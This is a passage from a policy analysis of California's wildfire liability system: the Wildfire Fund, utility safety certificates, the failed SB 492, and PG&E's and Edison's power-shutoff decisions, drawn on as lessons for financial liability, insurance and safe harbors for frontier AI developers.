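California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted $500 million of damage as a critical harm. SB 53 sets its threshold at $1 billion. Each of the five developers named in the November lawsuit could probably pay $1 billion in damages, although OpenAI's reported insurance would cover less than a third of that.

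A disaster on the scale of the Eaton Fire or PG&E's fires would cost 15 to 30 times as much. Google and Meta could pay for it, but OpenAI and Anthropic could only if they had enough cash left or investors put in more. The disasters that most worry AI safety researchers are far larger. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. That is a hundred years of Alphabet's profit at its 2024 level, so no company's wealth would make much difference to victims.

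SB 53 does not require developers to show that they could pay for a catastrophe. A legislature that relied on liability to keep developers careful would have to require this, and Google and Anthropic would differ greatly in how much they could pay.

### Would a failed developer's models stay in use?

A bankrupt developer's models would probably keep running, at least for a while. A developer in Chapter 11 could keep selling access to them, as PG&E kept supplying power, if it could pay for the computers. If it closed, the model weights would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors, including the victims, would want the highest price for them. American bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take assets free of claims against the previous owner. The buyer could then put the model that caused the disaster back into service without owing the victims anything.

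Some models would remain available without a sale, including any whose weights the developer had published. Under a 2025 agreement, Microsoft also has rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032.

A government would have less reason to save an AI developer than California had to save PG&E, as long as customers could switch to a rival. But Schneier and Sanders already propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them.

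The greater danger may come during the bankruptcy. Monitoring a model for misuse costs money and brings in no revenue, and the people who do it can easily find other jobs. A regulator watched PG&E's power lines throughout its bankruptcy. A failing AI developer could keep its models running after most of its safety staff had left, and a bankruptcy judge would have no particular expertise in judging whether that was safe.

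## Wildfire funds, liability limits and safety certificates

PG&E's bankruptcy left California to choose between changing its liability rule, inverse condemnation, and finding more money to pay claims under it. A state commission recommended changing the rule, saying it harmed utilities, customers and victims. Governor Newsom and legislative leaders declined, according to Jazz 88.5's *California leaders won't change utilities' liability for now*. In July 2019, the state enacted AB 1054, which kept the rule but promised utilities financial protection after a fire if they had already met certain safety conditions.

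### The 2019 bargain

AB 1054 created the Wildfire Fund, a pool of about $21 billion that pays claims for fires started by California's three large private utilities. Shareholders and customers each contribute half. The companies paid $7.5 billion of the shareholders' $10.5 billion at the start and owe the rest over ten years. PG&E's share is about 64 percent, Edison's 32 percent and SDG&E's 4 percent. The California Earthquake Authority says the formula reflects each company's territory size, population and risk. Customers pay through a monthly charge that runs until the end of 2035, so the fund has never held the full $21 billion. The companies also had to spend $5 billion on fire safety without earning their usual profit on it.

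After a fire, the money moves in four steps:

1. The utility pays the first $1 billion of claims in any year, normally from insurance.
2. The fund pays the rest as the utility settles with victims and their insurers.
3. The state commission holds a prudence review.
4. If the utility was prudent, it owes the fund nothing. If it was not, its shareholders have to repay the fund.

A safety certificate helps a utility in the prudence review and also if it has to repay the fund. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, which AB 1054 set up, issues the certificates, and each lasts a year. To get one, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan, a board safety committee and a pay scheme that rewards executives for safety. It also has to act on the findings of reviews of its safety culture.

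The commission presumes that a utility with a safety certificate acted reasonably unless someone, such as a consumer group, raises a serious doubt. The utility then has to prove that it acted reasonably, as SDG&E had to in 2017.

The certificate also caps what shareholders repay. Over any three years, they owe no more than 20 percent of their own investment in the company's power network. For Edison, that cap was about $4 billion in 2025. A utility loses the cap if it had no valid certificate on the day the fire started, or if the fund's administrator finds that the utility showed conscious or willful disregard for other people's rights and safety, rather than ordinary carelessness.

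### A $10 billion fire under these rules

Suppose a utility of Edison's size starts a fire that leads to $10 billion in claims. Insurance covers $1 billion and the fund pays $9 billion. The commission then decides whether the utility was prudent:

| Finding | Shareholders repay | Fund bears |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent | $0 | $9 billion |
| Imprudent, with a certificate | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Imprudent, without a certificate | $9 billion | $0 |
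| Conscious or willful disregard | $9 billion | $0 |

Before 2019, the shareholders of an imprudent utility would have owed the whole $9 billion, and the company might have gone bankrupt. Victims benefit too, because they can collect without waiting for the prudence review or worrying about the company's share price.

In this example, the certificate saves the shareholders of a careless company $5 billion, which is a strong reason to get one. But a certified company has less reason to worry about how large a fire becomes, because its shareholders would repay the same $4 billion whether claims were $5 billion or $20 billion. If they had already repaid $3 billion for another fire the year before, they would repay only $1 billion for this one.

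The fund also spreads the cost among companies. Previously, if a utility had acted prudently, its own customers paid for the fire. Now the customers and shareholders of all three utilities share the cost, so people in San Francisco help pay for a fire near Los Angeles. Unlike an insurance premium, a company's contributions do not rise if its safety record gets worse.

### Why regulators seldom refuse a certificate

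A certificate improves safety only if an unsafe utility might fail to get one. In 2022 the California State Auditor found that the safety office had approved utilities' wildfire plans despite serious deficiencies and issued certificates anyway.

PG&E received a safety certificate in January 2021 even though less than 5 percent of its extra tree trimming in 2020 was on the 20 power lines it had ranked as the most dangerous. In April the state commission put PG&E under closer supervision because of the trimming, and in July a tree fell against one of its lines and started the Dixie Fire.

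Utilities' wildfire plans have improved. According to the California State Assembly, plans filed before a 2016 law rarely changed and gave little evidence that their precautions worked. But a good plan still helps little if crews carry it out poorly, for example by trimming the wrong trees.

Refusing a certificate is also drastic, because the utility would immediately lose the cap and the presumption that it was prudent, and lenders would probably charge it more. Each extra percentage point in a utility's financing costs adds about $5 to a household's monthly bill, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026). Utilities know that a regulator is unlikely to risk these consequences to get a few hundred more inspections.

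The Authority credits the certificates with improving the utilities' safety cultures. That may be right, although the Authority runs the fund and has an interest in defending the arrangement. The Authority also warns that some of the safety conditions are not legal requirements, and that utilities meet them only to get the certificate's benefits. If the fund ran out, utilities would have much less reason to meet them. The Authority therefore wants the legislature to write the conditions into law.

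### One fire against the whole fund

The state expected the fund to last 10 to 15 years while the utilities made their lines safer. The fund was five and a half years old when the Eaton Fire started. The only earlier large claim, for the Dixie Fire, was roughly $1 billion.

Fire officials concluded in August 2026 that Edison's equipment had sparked the Eaton Fire, which killed 19 people (Claims Journal, *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles*, 2026). Edison had received a new safety certificate in December 2024, weeks before the fire, so the commission will presume it acted prudently unless someone raises a serious doubt. Even if Edison loses the review, its shareholders would repay only about $4 billion. If claims came to $15 billion, the early estimate for insured losses alone, the fund would still lose a net $10 billion.

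The credit agency S&P cut Edison's rating to one step above junk in September 2025, partly because the fund looked too small, according to Risk & Insurance. The same month, the legislature passed SB 254, which created a separate account of up to $18 billion, including $9 billion from customers. The account covers only fires that start on or after September 19, 2025, so Eaton Fire claims cannot be paid from it or deplete it. LAist reported that critics saw the utilities as among the biggest winners from that year's package of energy laws.

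### The options in the 2026 study

SB 254 also required the Authority to study what should complement or replace the fund. In its April 2026 report, the Authority estimated that a fund would need about $36 billion, twice what SB 254 provided, to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

The state could also reduce the claims, or take on more of the risk itself. The Authority's options include:

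- **Ending inverse condemnation.** Property owners would have to prove that the utility was negligent, as they do in other states.
- **Ending subrogation.** Stopping insurers' claims against utilities might cut settlement costs by 35 to 40 percent.
- **Defining an acceptable level of fire risk.** A utility that met the standard would count as prudent, and could use its compliance as a defense to a negligence claim.
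- **Creating a state-sponsored wildfire insurer.** It would need $25 billion in capital, and might have to charge each policyholder $1,900 to $2,000 after an extreme disaster.

Ending subrogation would save utilities money mainly by moving the cost to insurers, who would raise premiums. Higher premiums might give some homeowners a reason to protect their houses, if insurers offered discounts for doing so. But insurance is already hard to get where fire risk is greatest. By 2024 the state's insurer of last resort had 43 percent of the market in the ZIP codes with very high fire risk.

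Supporters of reform argue that paying for fires through electricity bills is unfair. Lower-income households spend two to five times as large a share of their income on wildfire charges as richer households do. Insurance premiums depend at least partly on the house being insured.

Ending inverse condemnation would take more from victims. If the state also let a utility use compliance as a defense, a family whose house burned down in a fire started by the utility's power line might have no claim. The Authority presents these as separate options and says its risk standard could work without ending inverse condemnation.

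### The failure of SB 492

*California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill* (Austin, 2026) reports that Newsom asked the legislature in August 2026 to reduce what utilities pay some wildfire victims and to bar insurers from suing utilities. He hoped this would steady electricity rates.

Groups that would have paid under the plan objected to it. Joy Chen, who leads a network of Los Angeles fire survivors, called it a "massive transfer of liability" (Fortune, 2026). Insurers ran advertisements against a "utility bailout", and local governments wanted utilities to keep paying the full cost of rebuilding public property. *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) noted that the utilities were not in imminent financial danger and that their profits had risen the year before. The state's firefighters' union supported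 Newsom, and PBS reported an economist's argument for reducing utilities' liability.

The critics were right that Newsom's plan would mostly have moved the cost. But keeping the present rule also costs money, because someone must refill the fund after each large fire. So far, customers have paid half.

Newsom then settled for a compromise, SB 492, which set no limit on survivors' compensation and let insurers keep suing utilities (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session*). The bill would have paid victims faster, stopped investors from speculating on insurance claims, and barred executives from receiving bonuses if their company's equipment started a fire that damaged or destroyed more than 500 buildings.

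The Assembly dropped the bill on September 1 without voting on it. Some reports of a deal were out of date within hours, and Baratta (2026) added an update to *California Wildfire Package Preserves Survivors' Legal Rights* the same day. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Wildfire costs loom over California legislative session* that PG&E's shares had fallen by 20 percent and Edison's by 23 percent after the legislature decided not to shield the companies.

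The utilities did not give up, and Edison's Pizarro called for a special session, which only the governor can convene, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026). In late October, Walters's *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot* (2026) reported only speculation about one. A press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, *LA Times Reports PG&E and Edison Have Secret Thanksgiving Surprise* (2026), accused PG&E and Edison of planning to use a special session to limit their shareholders' liability. Newsom had apparently not called one by the end of November, and he leaves office in January.

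### Liability limits in other western states

Several other western states have made it harder for victims to win lawsuits against utilities. Idaho and Montana passed laws in 2025 that have courts presume a utility took reasonable care if it followed a state-approved wildfire plan, unless the victim proves otherwise. Wyoming also protects utilities that follow an approved plan. Utah limits some damages and lets its largest utility charge customers to build up a fire fund. Hawaii told its utilities commission to cap the total a utility would pay for a future catastrophic fire. Oregon's legislature considered both a fund and safety certificates in 2025 but passed neither.

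Unlike these laws, California's preserves the homeowner's right to compensation, and a safety certificate affects how much shareholders repay the fund. In Idaho, a homeowner may get nothing because the utility followed a plan that turned out to be inadequate. Laws like Idaho's are too new to show whether they make utilities more careful. They give a utility good reason to follow its plan, but little reason to go beyond it.

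### Requiring AI developers to carry insurance

AI has no equivalent of the Wildfire Fund, so we mostly have to infer from utilities how these policies would work for AI. The simplest policy is to require frontier developers to insure against the harm they might cause. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for bad practices. The Texas insurance rule, for example, shifted oil and gas production toward companies with better records.

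California's utilities show how insurance can fail as a safeguard. After the fires of 2017 and 2018, commercial wildfire insurance became so expensive that the state commission eventually let PG&E and Edison insure themselves with money from their customers. An outside insurer no longer loses money on the first $1 billion of damage if either utility is careless.

The same could happen sooner in AI, because some insurers already want to exclude it from ordinary policies. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover. If a legislature required $1 billion of cover, the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53, insurers would in effect decide who could train a frontier model, and they might refuse everyone. If the legislature let companies put up their own money instead, Google could easily do so, and the rule would mainly burden developers that depend on investors. A legislature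 might do better to require as much insurance as the market will sell and raise the amount as insurers learn more, though for some years this would do little for victims of a large disaster.

### A pooled fund for AI disasters

If all frontier developers paid into a fund, victims could collect even if the developer responsible went bankrupt, which is the best reason to copy California's wildfire fund. PG&E's earlier victims waited years for 71 percent of their awards, whereas Edison's victims can draw on money the state began collecting in 2019.

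The Wildfire Fund has a serious flaw as a safety measure because a careless utility pays no more into it than a careful one. The nuclear industry has a better arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires each plant to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country pay up to about $166 million per reactor toward the rest, so even the owner of a safe plant has a reason to worry about safety at the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

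AI developers could promise to pay for one another's disasters, as the owners of nuclear reactors do. Each would then want to know whether its rivals' test environments were secure. But there are only a few frontier developers, compared with more than 90 reactors, so each would have to promise billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay just when a disaster had frightened their investors.

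Collecting the money in advance would avoid this problem if someone could work out what each developer should pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against the largest disasters and charge them fees based on risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. This would reward careful developers if the estimates were roughly right. But estimates for AI would start with far less evidence than the decades of fire records California had, and even with those records, one fire may empty the state's fund years earlier than planned.

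A levy would also be harder to collect from AI companies, because their customers could switch to a foreign or freely available model whose maker paid nothing into the fund.

### Strict liability with a limit

Trout's proposal, modeled on nuclear power, would make frontier developers strictly liable, up to a fixed limit, for catastrophes and for accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out whether to sue a customer or a chipmaker. The developer would also have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, though he does not think they could replace regulators.

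A liability limit makes insurance possible, because no insurer will promise to pay an unlimited amount. It weakens the incentive to be careful only for companies that could pay more than the limit. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, a $20 billion limit would change nothing for a developer worth $20 billion, but it would excuse Alphabet from paying $80 billion, much of which it could eventually pay. California avoids some of this problem by tying its limit to the size of the utility, and an AI law could tie its limit to the value of the developer.

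A legislature would also have to decide whether to limit what developers pay or what victims can collect. California limits how much a utility must repay the wildfire fund, and victims can still claim in full as long as the fund lasts. The Price-Anderson Act limits what victims of a nuclear accident can collect. If damage exceeded about $16 billion, they would have to ask Congress for the rest. Nobody knows how well that would work, because even Three Mile Island led to only about $71 million in payments.

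Another reason to be wary of liability limits is that California's utilities kept seeking protection after they won a cap in 2019. They won a second wildfire fund in 2025 and asked for more protection in 2026. AI developers might do the same after their first disaster, when governments and hospitals that depend on their models would be most anxious to keep them in business.

### Safe harbors for audited developers

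Some state bills would protect AI developers that submit to outside checks or publish information about safety. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers. Certified developers could have used their certificates as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. SB 3444, an Illinois bill, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published safety and transparency reports. The Illinois bill would require much less of developers than California requires of its utilities, which must publish their plans and get a regulator to approve them.

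SB 813 also resembled Idaho's wildfire law more than California's, because the certificate would have worked against the victim. A hospital harmed by a certified developer's model might not have been paid if an auditor had missed a fault in the model, whereas a California homeowner still gets paid if the state's safety office misses a fault in a power line. A developer's certificate would be easier to defend if it limited only what the company had to repay to a fund, but that fund would have to be created first.

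An auditor may also be less independent than a public regulator. If private auditors compete for developers' fees, a developer can choose the most lenient one. Ball, whose own proposal uses similar auditors, answers that the government could revoke a negligent auditor's license, and every developer it had certified would then lose the safe harbor. That would give developers a reason to choose a strict auditor. But California's regulators have been reluctant to remove even one utility's protection. A government might be still more reluctant to expose several AI companies to lawsuits because their auditor had been negligent with one of them.

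Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A regulator could raise a developer's liability limit each time the developer missed a safety commitment, without removing the protection altogether. The protection should also depend on what the developer has actually done. The safety office would have found it harder to justify PG&E's January 2021 certificate if it had been required to check first which trees the company had trimmed.

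## How utilities decide to cut the power

A utility decides for itself when to cut the power, sometimes with less than an hour to act, and the state commission reviews the decision afterward. California adopted this arrangement after rejecting a utility's plan for shutoffs at fixed wind speeds. A safety certificate does not settle when a utility should cut the power.

### Where the authority comes from

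In December 2008, a year after its lines started the Witch Fire, SDG&E asked the CPUC for permission to cut the power whenever the wind reached a set speed. According to a later CPUC ruling, the proposed triggers were a sustained Santa Ana wind (a dry wind from the inland deserts) of 35 mph, or gusts of 55 mph with a sustained wind of 30 mph.

The commission rejected SDG&E's power shut-off plan in 2009. According to CPUC's *Assignment of the Proceeding*, SDG&E had not shown that the plan would reduce the number of wildfires, or that its benefits would outweigh the burden on people who lost power. CPUC's *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan* records that SDG&E had argued the October 2007 fires showed how dangerous strong Santa Ana winds could be in its territory. Two of those fires, the Witch and Guejito, merged and burned nearly 198,000 acres.

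SDG&E also wanted new terms of service that would protect it from liability for the shutoffs. CPUC's *Electric Tariff Rule 14* records opponents' objection that customers and their communities would then bear all the costs. After the commission rejected the plan, SDG&E could still cut the power in an emergency. But Commissioner John Bohn said in the Los Angeles Times' *PUC rejects San Diego utility's plan to turn off power* that, without the commission's backing, the utility's liability for fire damage would not be reduced.

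In 2012 the CPUC made clear that a windstorm could count as an emergency. Its *De-energizing* gives the example of Santa Ana winds that exceed what the power lines were designed for and threaten to topple live wires onto dry brush. The commission based utilities' authority to cut the power on the laws that require them to provide safe and reliable service. *A (Dangerous) New Normal* (2021), a law review article, argues that such broad authority undermines those laws.

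Most of the later rules concern how a utility carries out a shutoff. Since 2018, utilities have had to report each shutoff to the commission within ten working days. Decisions from 2019 to 2021 covered whom to warn, where people without power could get help, and how utilities should practice for shutoffs. In 2023 the commission gave its staff a faster way to penalize violations. The commission settled cases over shutoffs in 2021 for about $2.3 million from Edison and $1.8 million from PG&E, according to CPUC's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*.

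The commission also insists that a shutoff be a last resort, but it leaves the choice of wind speed to each utility.

### A shutoff in Kern County

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2025) describes a small shutoff in the mountains of southern Kern County. On Thursday, January 9, 2025, the company's meteorologists forecast a Santa Ana wind for the following Monday. By 9:51 the next morning, PG&E had a first list of lines to shut off. It opened its emergency center at 3 p.m., invited the commission to join online, and by 4:38 had alerted the county, the fire chief, phone companies and the local water district.

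Customers got their first notice late on Saturday morning and another on Sunday. Twenty-seven of them had registered a medical need for electricity. PG&E contacted these customers every hour until they responded, and sent someone to the door if they did not.

PG&E planned to cut the power on Monday morning, but between 9 and 10 p.m. on Sunday the wind rose sharply and the humidity fell. By 10:30 several weather stations were recording sustained winds above 20 mph and gusts above 35 mph. At 10:45 PG&E decided to cut the power about eight hours ahead of schedule. It cut the first circuit at 11:13 and the last line at 11:24.

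The decision belonged to PG&E's Officer-in-Charge, an executive advised by a Meteorologist-in-Charge. PG&E identifies both only by title. Mark Quinlan, a senior vice president, later verified the company's report under penalty of perjury.

Customers should also get a final warning one to four hours before a shutoff, if possible. None of the 583 customers got one. PG&E argued that the sudden change in the weather had made a warning impossible, and did not count the missing warnings as a failure. It also reported that it had learned no lessons from the event, which is hard to accept, because people might have had half an hour to get ready if it had prepared the warning on Sunday afternoon.

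On Wednesday afternoon PG&E decided that the dangerous weather had passed. The windiest station near one circuit was still recording gusts of 46 mph, so the published wind speeds do not fully explain the timing. About a dozen workers and three helicopters then inspected 52 miles of line and found no damage. The last customers got their power back at 4:29 p.m., after about 65 hours. Five days later, PG&E again cut power to 583 customers in the same area.

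### Choosing the lines

PG&E considers a shutoff only if the wind is strong and both the air and the vegetation are dry. The Tejon 1102 circuit served 573 of the 583 customers. The forecast there was for sustained winds of 33 mph and humidity of about 18 percent, with only 7 percent moisture in dead branches up to an inch thick.

If conditions are bad enough, the company looks for any of three dangers:

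- **A high chance of a catastrophic fire.** PG&E multiplies the probability that a line will start a fire by the probability that the fire will become catastrophic, then multiplies the result by 1,000. A score of seven or more points to a shutoff.
- **An especially destructive fire if one starts.** Simulations estimate how fast and how intensely it would burn. This covers rare causes that are hard to predict, such as an animal touching a wire.
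- **A known hazard.** Crews may not yet have removed a damaged tree or repaired faulty equipment.

Tejon 1102 scored 8.64. In the simulation, a fire there had flames more than 18 feet long and spread at about 1.6 miles an hour. A nearby circuit, Lamont 1104, scored only 1.13, but PG&E cut its power too. It had unresolved tree or equipment problems, which can justify a shutoff at a lower score. The wind at Lamont then reached 34 mph, above the forecast of 23 mph.

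To choose the threshold of seven, PG&E tested 68 versions of its rules on past weather and simulated more than 2,500 shutoffs. It wanted rules that would have prevented the fires its equipment started in high winds without cutting the power too often. The company concluded that the chosen rules could have prevented the Camp Fire and five other large fires. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because PG&E had used fires from the same years to set the threshold. Rules based on wind also miss some fires, such as the 2021 Dixie Fire, which was started by a tree that fell without a windstorm.

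An AI developer could not set a threshold this way, because it has no comparable record of past disasters.

Before PG&E shuts off a transmission line, which carries high-voltage power over long distances, it also has to ask the state's grid operator whether doing so would endanger the supply elsewhere. This check can take several hours.

### Comparing the fire with the outage

Before a shutoff, PG&E also compares the harm a fire might do with the harm from the outage. The commission has required this since 2021. PG&E estimates the following for each circuit, and combines them into a single score for the fire and another for the outage:

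| | Fire | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | People in the path of a simulated fire, multiplied by a death rate from past fires | Total minutes customers go without power, multiplied by a death rate from past blackouts |
| Lost service | Not counted | Total minutes without power, with extra weight for vulnerable customers |
| Money | Buildings in the path of the fire, multiplied by a cost per building | Cost of running the shutoff, plus a standard amount per customer |
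| **Score for Tejon 1102** | **16.8** | **3.6** |

The comparison supports a shutoff if the fire score is higher than the outage score. For Tejon 1102, the fire score was about 4.7 times the outage score. The scoring gives extra weight to rare disasters, so a fire that kills 100 people counts for more than 100 times as much as a fire that kills one.

PG&E's list of terms does not include the chance that a line will start a fire. If the calculation omits it too, PG&E is comparing a certain outage with a fire it assumes will happen. In that case, because the outage score for Tejon 1102 was about a fifth of the fire score, the shutoff would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a fire was more than roughly one in five. PG&E's forecast put the chance of a catastrophic fire at less than 1 percent for the worst place and time on the circuit, although the chance over the whole circuit and three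 days would be higher.

The ratio of 4.7 does not mean that the shutoff prevented 4.7 times as much harm as it caused. The shutoff was not necessarily a mistake, though. PG&E considers the chance of a fire separately when it chooses the lines, and its simulation may greatly understate the damage because it covers only the first eight hours of a fire.

PG&E does not have to follow the comparison either. It also cut power to a transmission line called Rose Tap, which had a fire score of zero and an outage score of 0.4. Rose Tap was outside the official fire-threat district, but PG&E explains that such lines can lose power because they connect to lines inside it.

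### Smaller shutoffs and faster switches

SDG&E's 2008 plan relied on a few wind speeds. Edison now sets a threshold for each section of line that it can isolate with a remote switch. Replacing a section's bare wires with insulated ones usually lets Edison leave the power on in stronger winds. But it generally waits to raise the threshold until it has strengthened the whole section, because one weak stretch could still start a fire.

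New switches and weather stations can make a shutoff much smaller. Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026) gives the example of the Tungsten circuit, where one new switch and one new weather station reduced the number of customers likely to lose power from 1,645 to 65. In Kern County, PG&E used similar switches to keep the power on for about 477 customers, nearly as many as it cut off.

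Forecasts have become more detailed too. PG&E has more than 1,300 weather stations and estimates the fire danger for each two-kilometer square of land. A contractor runs more than 100 million fire simulations a day for the company. Edison has about 2,000 weather stations and 200 cameras, according to Sahay (2026), in *Southern California Edison warns of potential wildfire-related power shutoffs*.

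Even so, Edison's shutoffs have become more frequent. It had 12 in 2020 and 8 in 2023, then 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Edison attributes the increase to extreme weather, better forecasting models and stricter thresholds. It also decided that another 130,000 customers lived in areas where it might need to cut the power, according to LAist (2025). More precise equipment lets a utility avoid cutting power to people who are not in danger, but better information may also reveal danger the utility had not expected.

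Utilities still warn many people who never lose power. Claims Journal's *California Fire Danger Has Utilities Set for Broad Shutoffs* (2026) reported that more than 345,000 homes and businesses across California faced possible cuts in October 2026. Edison alone had warned that it might cut off 245,700 customers. MyNewsLA's *Thousands Affected by SoCal Ed Power Shut Offs* (2026) reported about 35,000 without power in Los Angeles County on October 16, with almost 70,000 more at risk.

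Fast-trip settings let a utility leave the power on until a fault occurs. Ordinarily, the equipment that protects a line waits briefly after detecting a fault before it cuts the current, in case a branch has only brushed the wire. With fast-trip settings, it cuts the current within about a tenth of a second, which leaves less time for an arc to start a fire. Southern California Edison also uses a device that almost instantly reduces the energy released by a fallen line (Southern California Edison, 2025).

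With these settings, a squirrel or a branch can black out a neighborhood without warning, and crews may have to inspect the line before they restore power. The equipment also reacts only after a fault has begun, and it can miss a wire lying on dry ground because too little current flows. Before the Kern County shutoff, PG&E had turned on its fast-trip settings and turned off its automatic reclosers, but it judged the remaining danger too high.

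### Two fires where the power stayed on

Hawaiian Electric had no shutoff program and left the power on when high winds reached Maui in August 2023, although the National Weather Service had issued a fire warning. Its chief executive, Shelee Kimura, later defended this by pointing out that some people depended on electricity for medical equipment and that Lahaina needed it to pump water for firefighters.

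Shutoffs do real harm, but a utility can prepare for them with batteries and backup generators. Maui's fire department concluded in 2024 that the Lahaina fire started in the morning, when Hawaiian Electric restored current to broken lines. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it flared up again that afternoon. A shutoff program might have helped by cutting the power before the lines broke and by requiring an inspection before turning it back on. Hawaiian Electric started such a program in July 2024.

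Edison had a large shutoff program when the Eaton Fire started on January 7, 2025. About two hours earlier, it had cut power to the smaller distribution lines near where the fire began, according to Energy Connects' *Edison Move to Keep LA Power Lines Operating Draws Scrutiny*. But it left the transmission lines through Eaton Canyon energized.

Steven Powell, who runs Edison, said the utility usually considers cutting transmission lines only when winds reach 60 to 80 mph, and its readings were below that range. The Los Angeles Times' *Altadena winds weren't strong enough to warrant Edison shutting off transmission lines* (2025) reported gusts of 59 mph at Edison's canyon weather station at about 6 p.m., just before the fire. The same station had recorded 63 mph at 2:20 that afternoon. Nobody knows how strong the wind was at the tower, which stands higher in the hills.

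Five days later in Kern County, PG&E cut four transmission lines in a storm whose gusts near the lines never exceeded 56 mph. PG&E had much less to lose, because those lines directly served only five customers, while Los Angeles depends on transmission lines to import much of its electricity. Wara, the Stanford scholar, called criticism of Edison's decision "Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning that it relied on hindsight.

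A shutoff might also have been dangerous. The Los Angeles Times (2025) found records showing that Edison was warned less than three years before the fire that shutting down some lines could overload others, causing them to overheat and spark. Edison repeatedly delayed work that some experts thought could have reduced this risk. By the day of the fire, it may have had no safe way to cut the power in the canyon.

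In August 2026, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026) attributed the fire to electrical arcing at a tower that was out of service. An idle line has no power supply, so the energy probably came from the live lines nearby. Edison based its wind threshold on the strength of its working lines, which would not protect against an idle line that became live by accident.

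Edison had reasons to reconsider its approach before the fire. In 2019 it cut power elsewhere but left transmission lines on near Sylmar, where the Saddleridge fire started beneath one of its towers and destroyed 17 buildings (Los Angeles Times, *Should Edison have shut off more power before Saddleridge fire?*, 2019). State officials had also urged Edison since 2022 to track the weather more often, according to NBC reporter Van Derbeken.

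In Altadena that day, firefighters answered at least 30 calls about fallen or arcing wires before 6 p.m., but Edison left most of the town's circuits on, according to OPB's *5 takeaways from NPR's investigation into the role of distribution lines* (2025). The calls suggest that a utility should watch for damage as well as wind speed when it decides whether to cut the power, though they do not show that the town's wires caused the main fire.

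### Criticism for cutting too much

Nine months after the Eaton Fire, the commission's president, Alice Reynolds, wrote to Powell with the opposite complaint. In her letter, *SCE's Public Safety Power Shutoff Program* (CPUC, 2025), she objected that Edison's shutoffs were too large and too long, and that the company gave customers poor notice. Edison had carried out 20 shutoffs in 2024, more than all the state's other utilities combined. In two shutoffs in January 2025, it cut off 515,589 customers and 10,174 critical facilities, which include hospitals and water systems. One shutoff lasted 15 days.

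Reynolds did not mention the Eaton Fire or transmission lines. She ordered Edison to meet with regulators every two weeks and show how it would make its shutoffs smaller and shorter.

Powell replied ten days later in his *October 3, 2025 Letter Regarding SCE's Public Safety Power Shutoff Program*. He accepted that Edison had not always met expectations, but added that after the January storms its crews had found at least 97 cases of damage that could have started fires if the lines had been live. As with PG&E's inspections in 2019, nobody can tell how many of these cases would have started fires.

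Reynolds and Powell both described real harm, but regulators can see the harm from a shutoff much more easily. People complain when their power goes out, and the utility must report how many customers it cut off and for how long. If the utility leaves a dangerous line on and nothing happens, few people will ask whether leaving it on was wise.

In its action plan, published in May 2026 in response to Reynolds's letter, Edison promised stronger lines, better forecasts, faster inspections and more reliable warnings. These could reduce both fires and outages, but they take time, and Edison does not expect to finish strengthening the Tungsten circuit until August 2027. Until then, it will have to choose between risking a fire and cutting the power during high winds.

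## What power cuts prevent, what they cost and who pays

PG&E was in bankruptcy over earlier fires when it began the largest power shutoffs in California's history. In the second week of October 2019, it forecast dangerous winds and cut power to more than 700,000 customers (household and business accounts). Nearly 2 million people lost power, according to KTVU's *California regulator sanctions PG&E over power outages*. Later that month, PG&E cut off almost a million customers, or about 2.7 million people.

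The company had advised people to prepare for more than 48 hours without electricity. It aimed to restore power within 48 hours, and the state commission's president, Marybel Batjer, told it to aim for 12.

PG&E admitted that it had carried out the first October shutoff poorly. The CPUC later found that during three shutoffs that fall, the company failed to give about 50,000 customers advance notice, including 1,100 who had registered a medical need for electricity. Its website did not work for most of one shutoff. People who did get through found inaccurate outage maps, and emergency agencies could not open the secure pages where PG&E was supposed to share data with them.

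### Counting fires that never started

PG&E's inspectors found 550 instances of wind damage after one of these shutoffs, according to Energy Central. Utilities count damage because nobody can observe a fire that a shutoff prevented. A few years without a destructive fire are also weak evidence that shutoffs work, since a very small number of fires cause most of the harm.

*Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) covers almost 1,900 past fires started by PG&E's equipment. About 95 percent burned less than 10 acres, and 0.5 percent burned more than 10,000. The Camp Fire destroyed two-thirds of the buildings lost to fires from PG&E's equipment between 2015 and 2023.

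If all 550 instances of damage had started fires, and those fires had grown as past ones did, about 25 would have burned more than 10 acres and two or three would have burned more than 10,000. The true numbers could be lower, because much of the damage might not have started a fire. They could also be higher, because strong winds would have spread the flames, and because inspectors cannot find a branch that touched a dead wire and then blew away.

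Even where a shutoff prevented a fire, a milder precaution might have prevented it too. The best evidence comes from fast-trip settings, which leave the power on until something touches the line.

### How well fast-trip settings work

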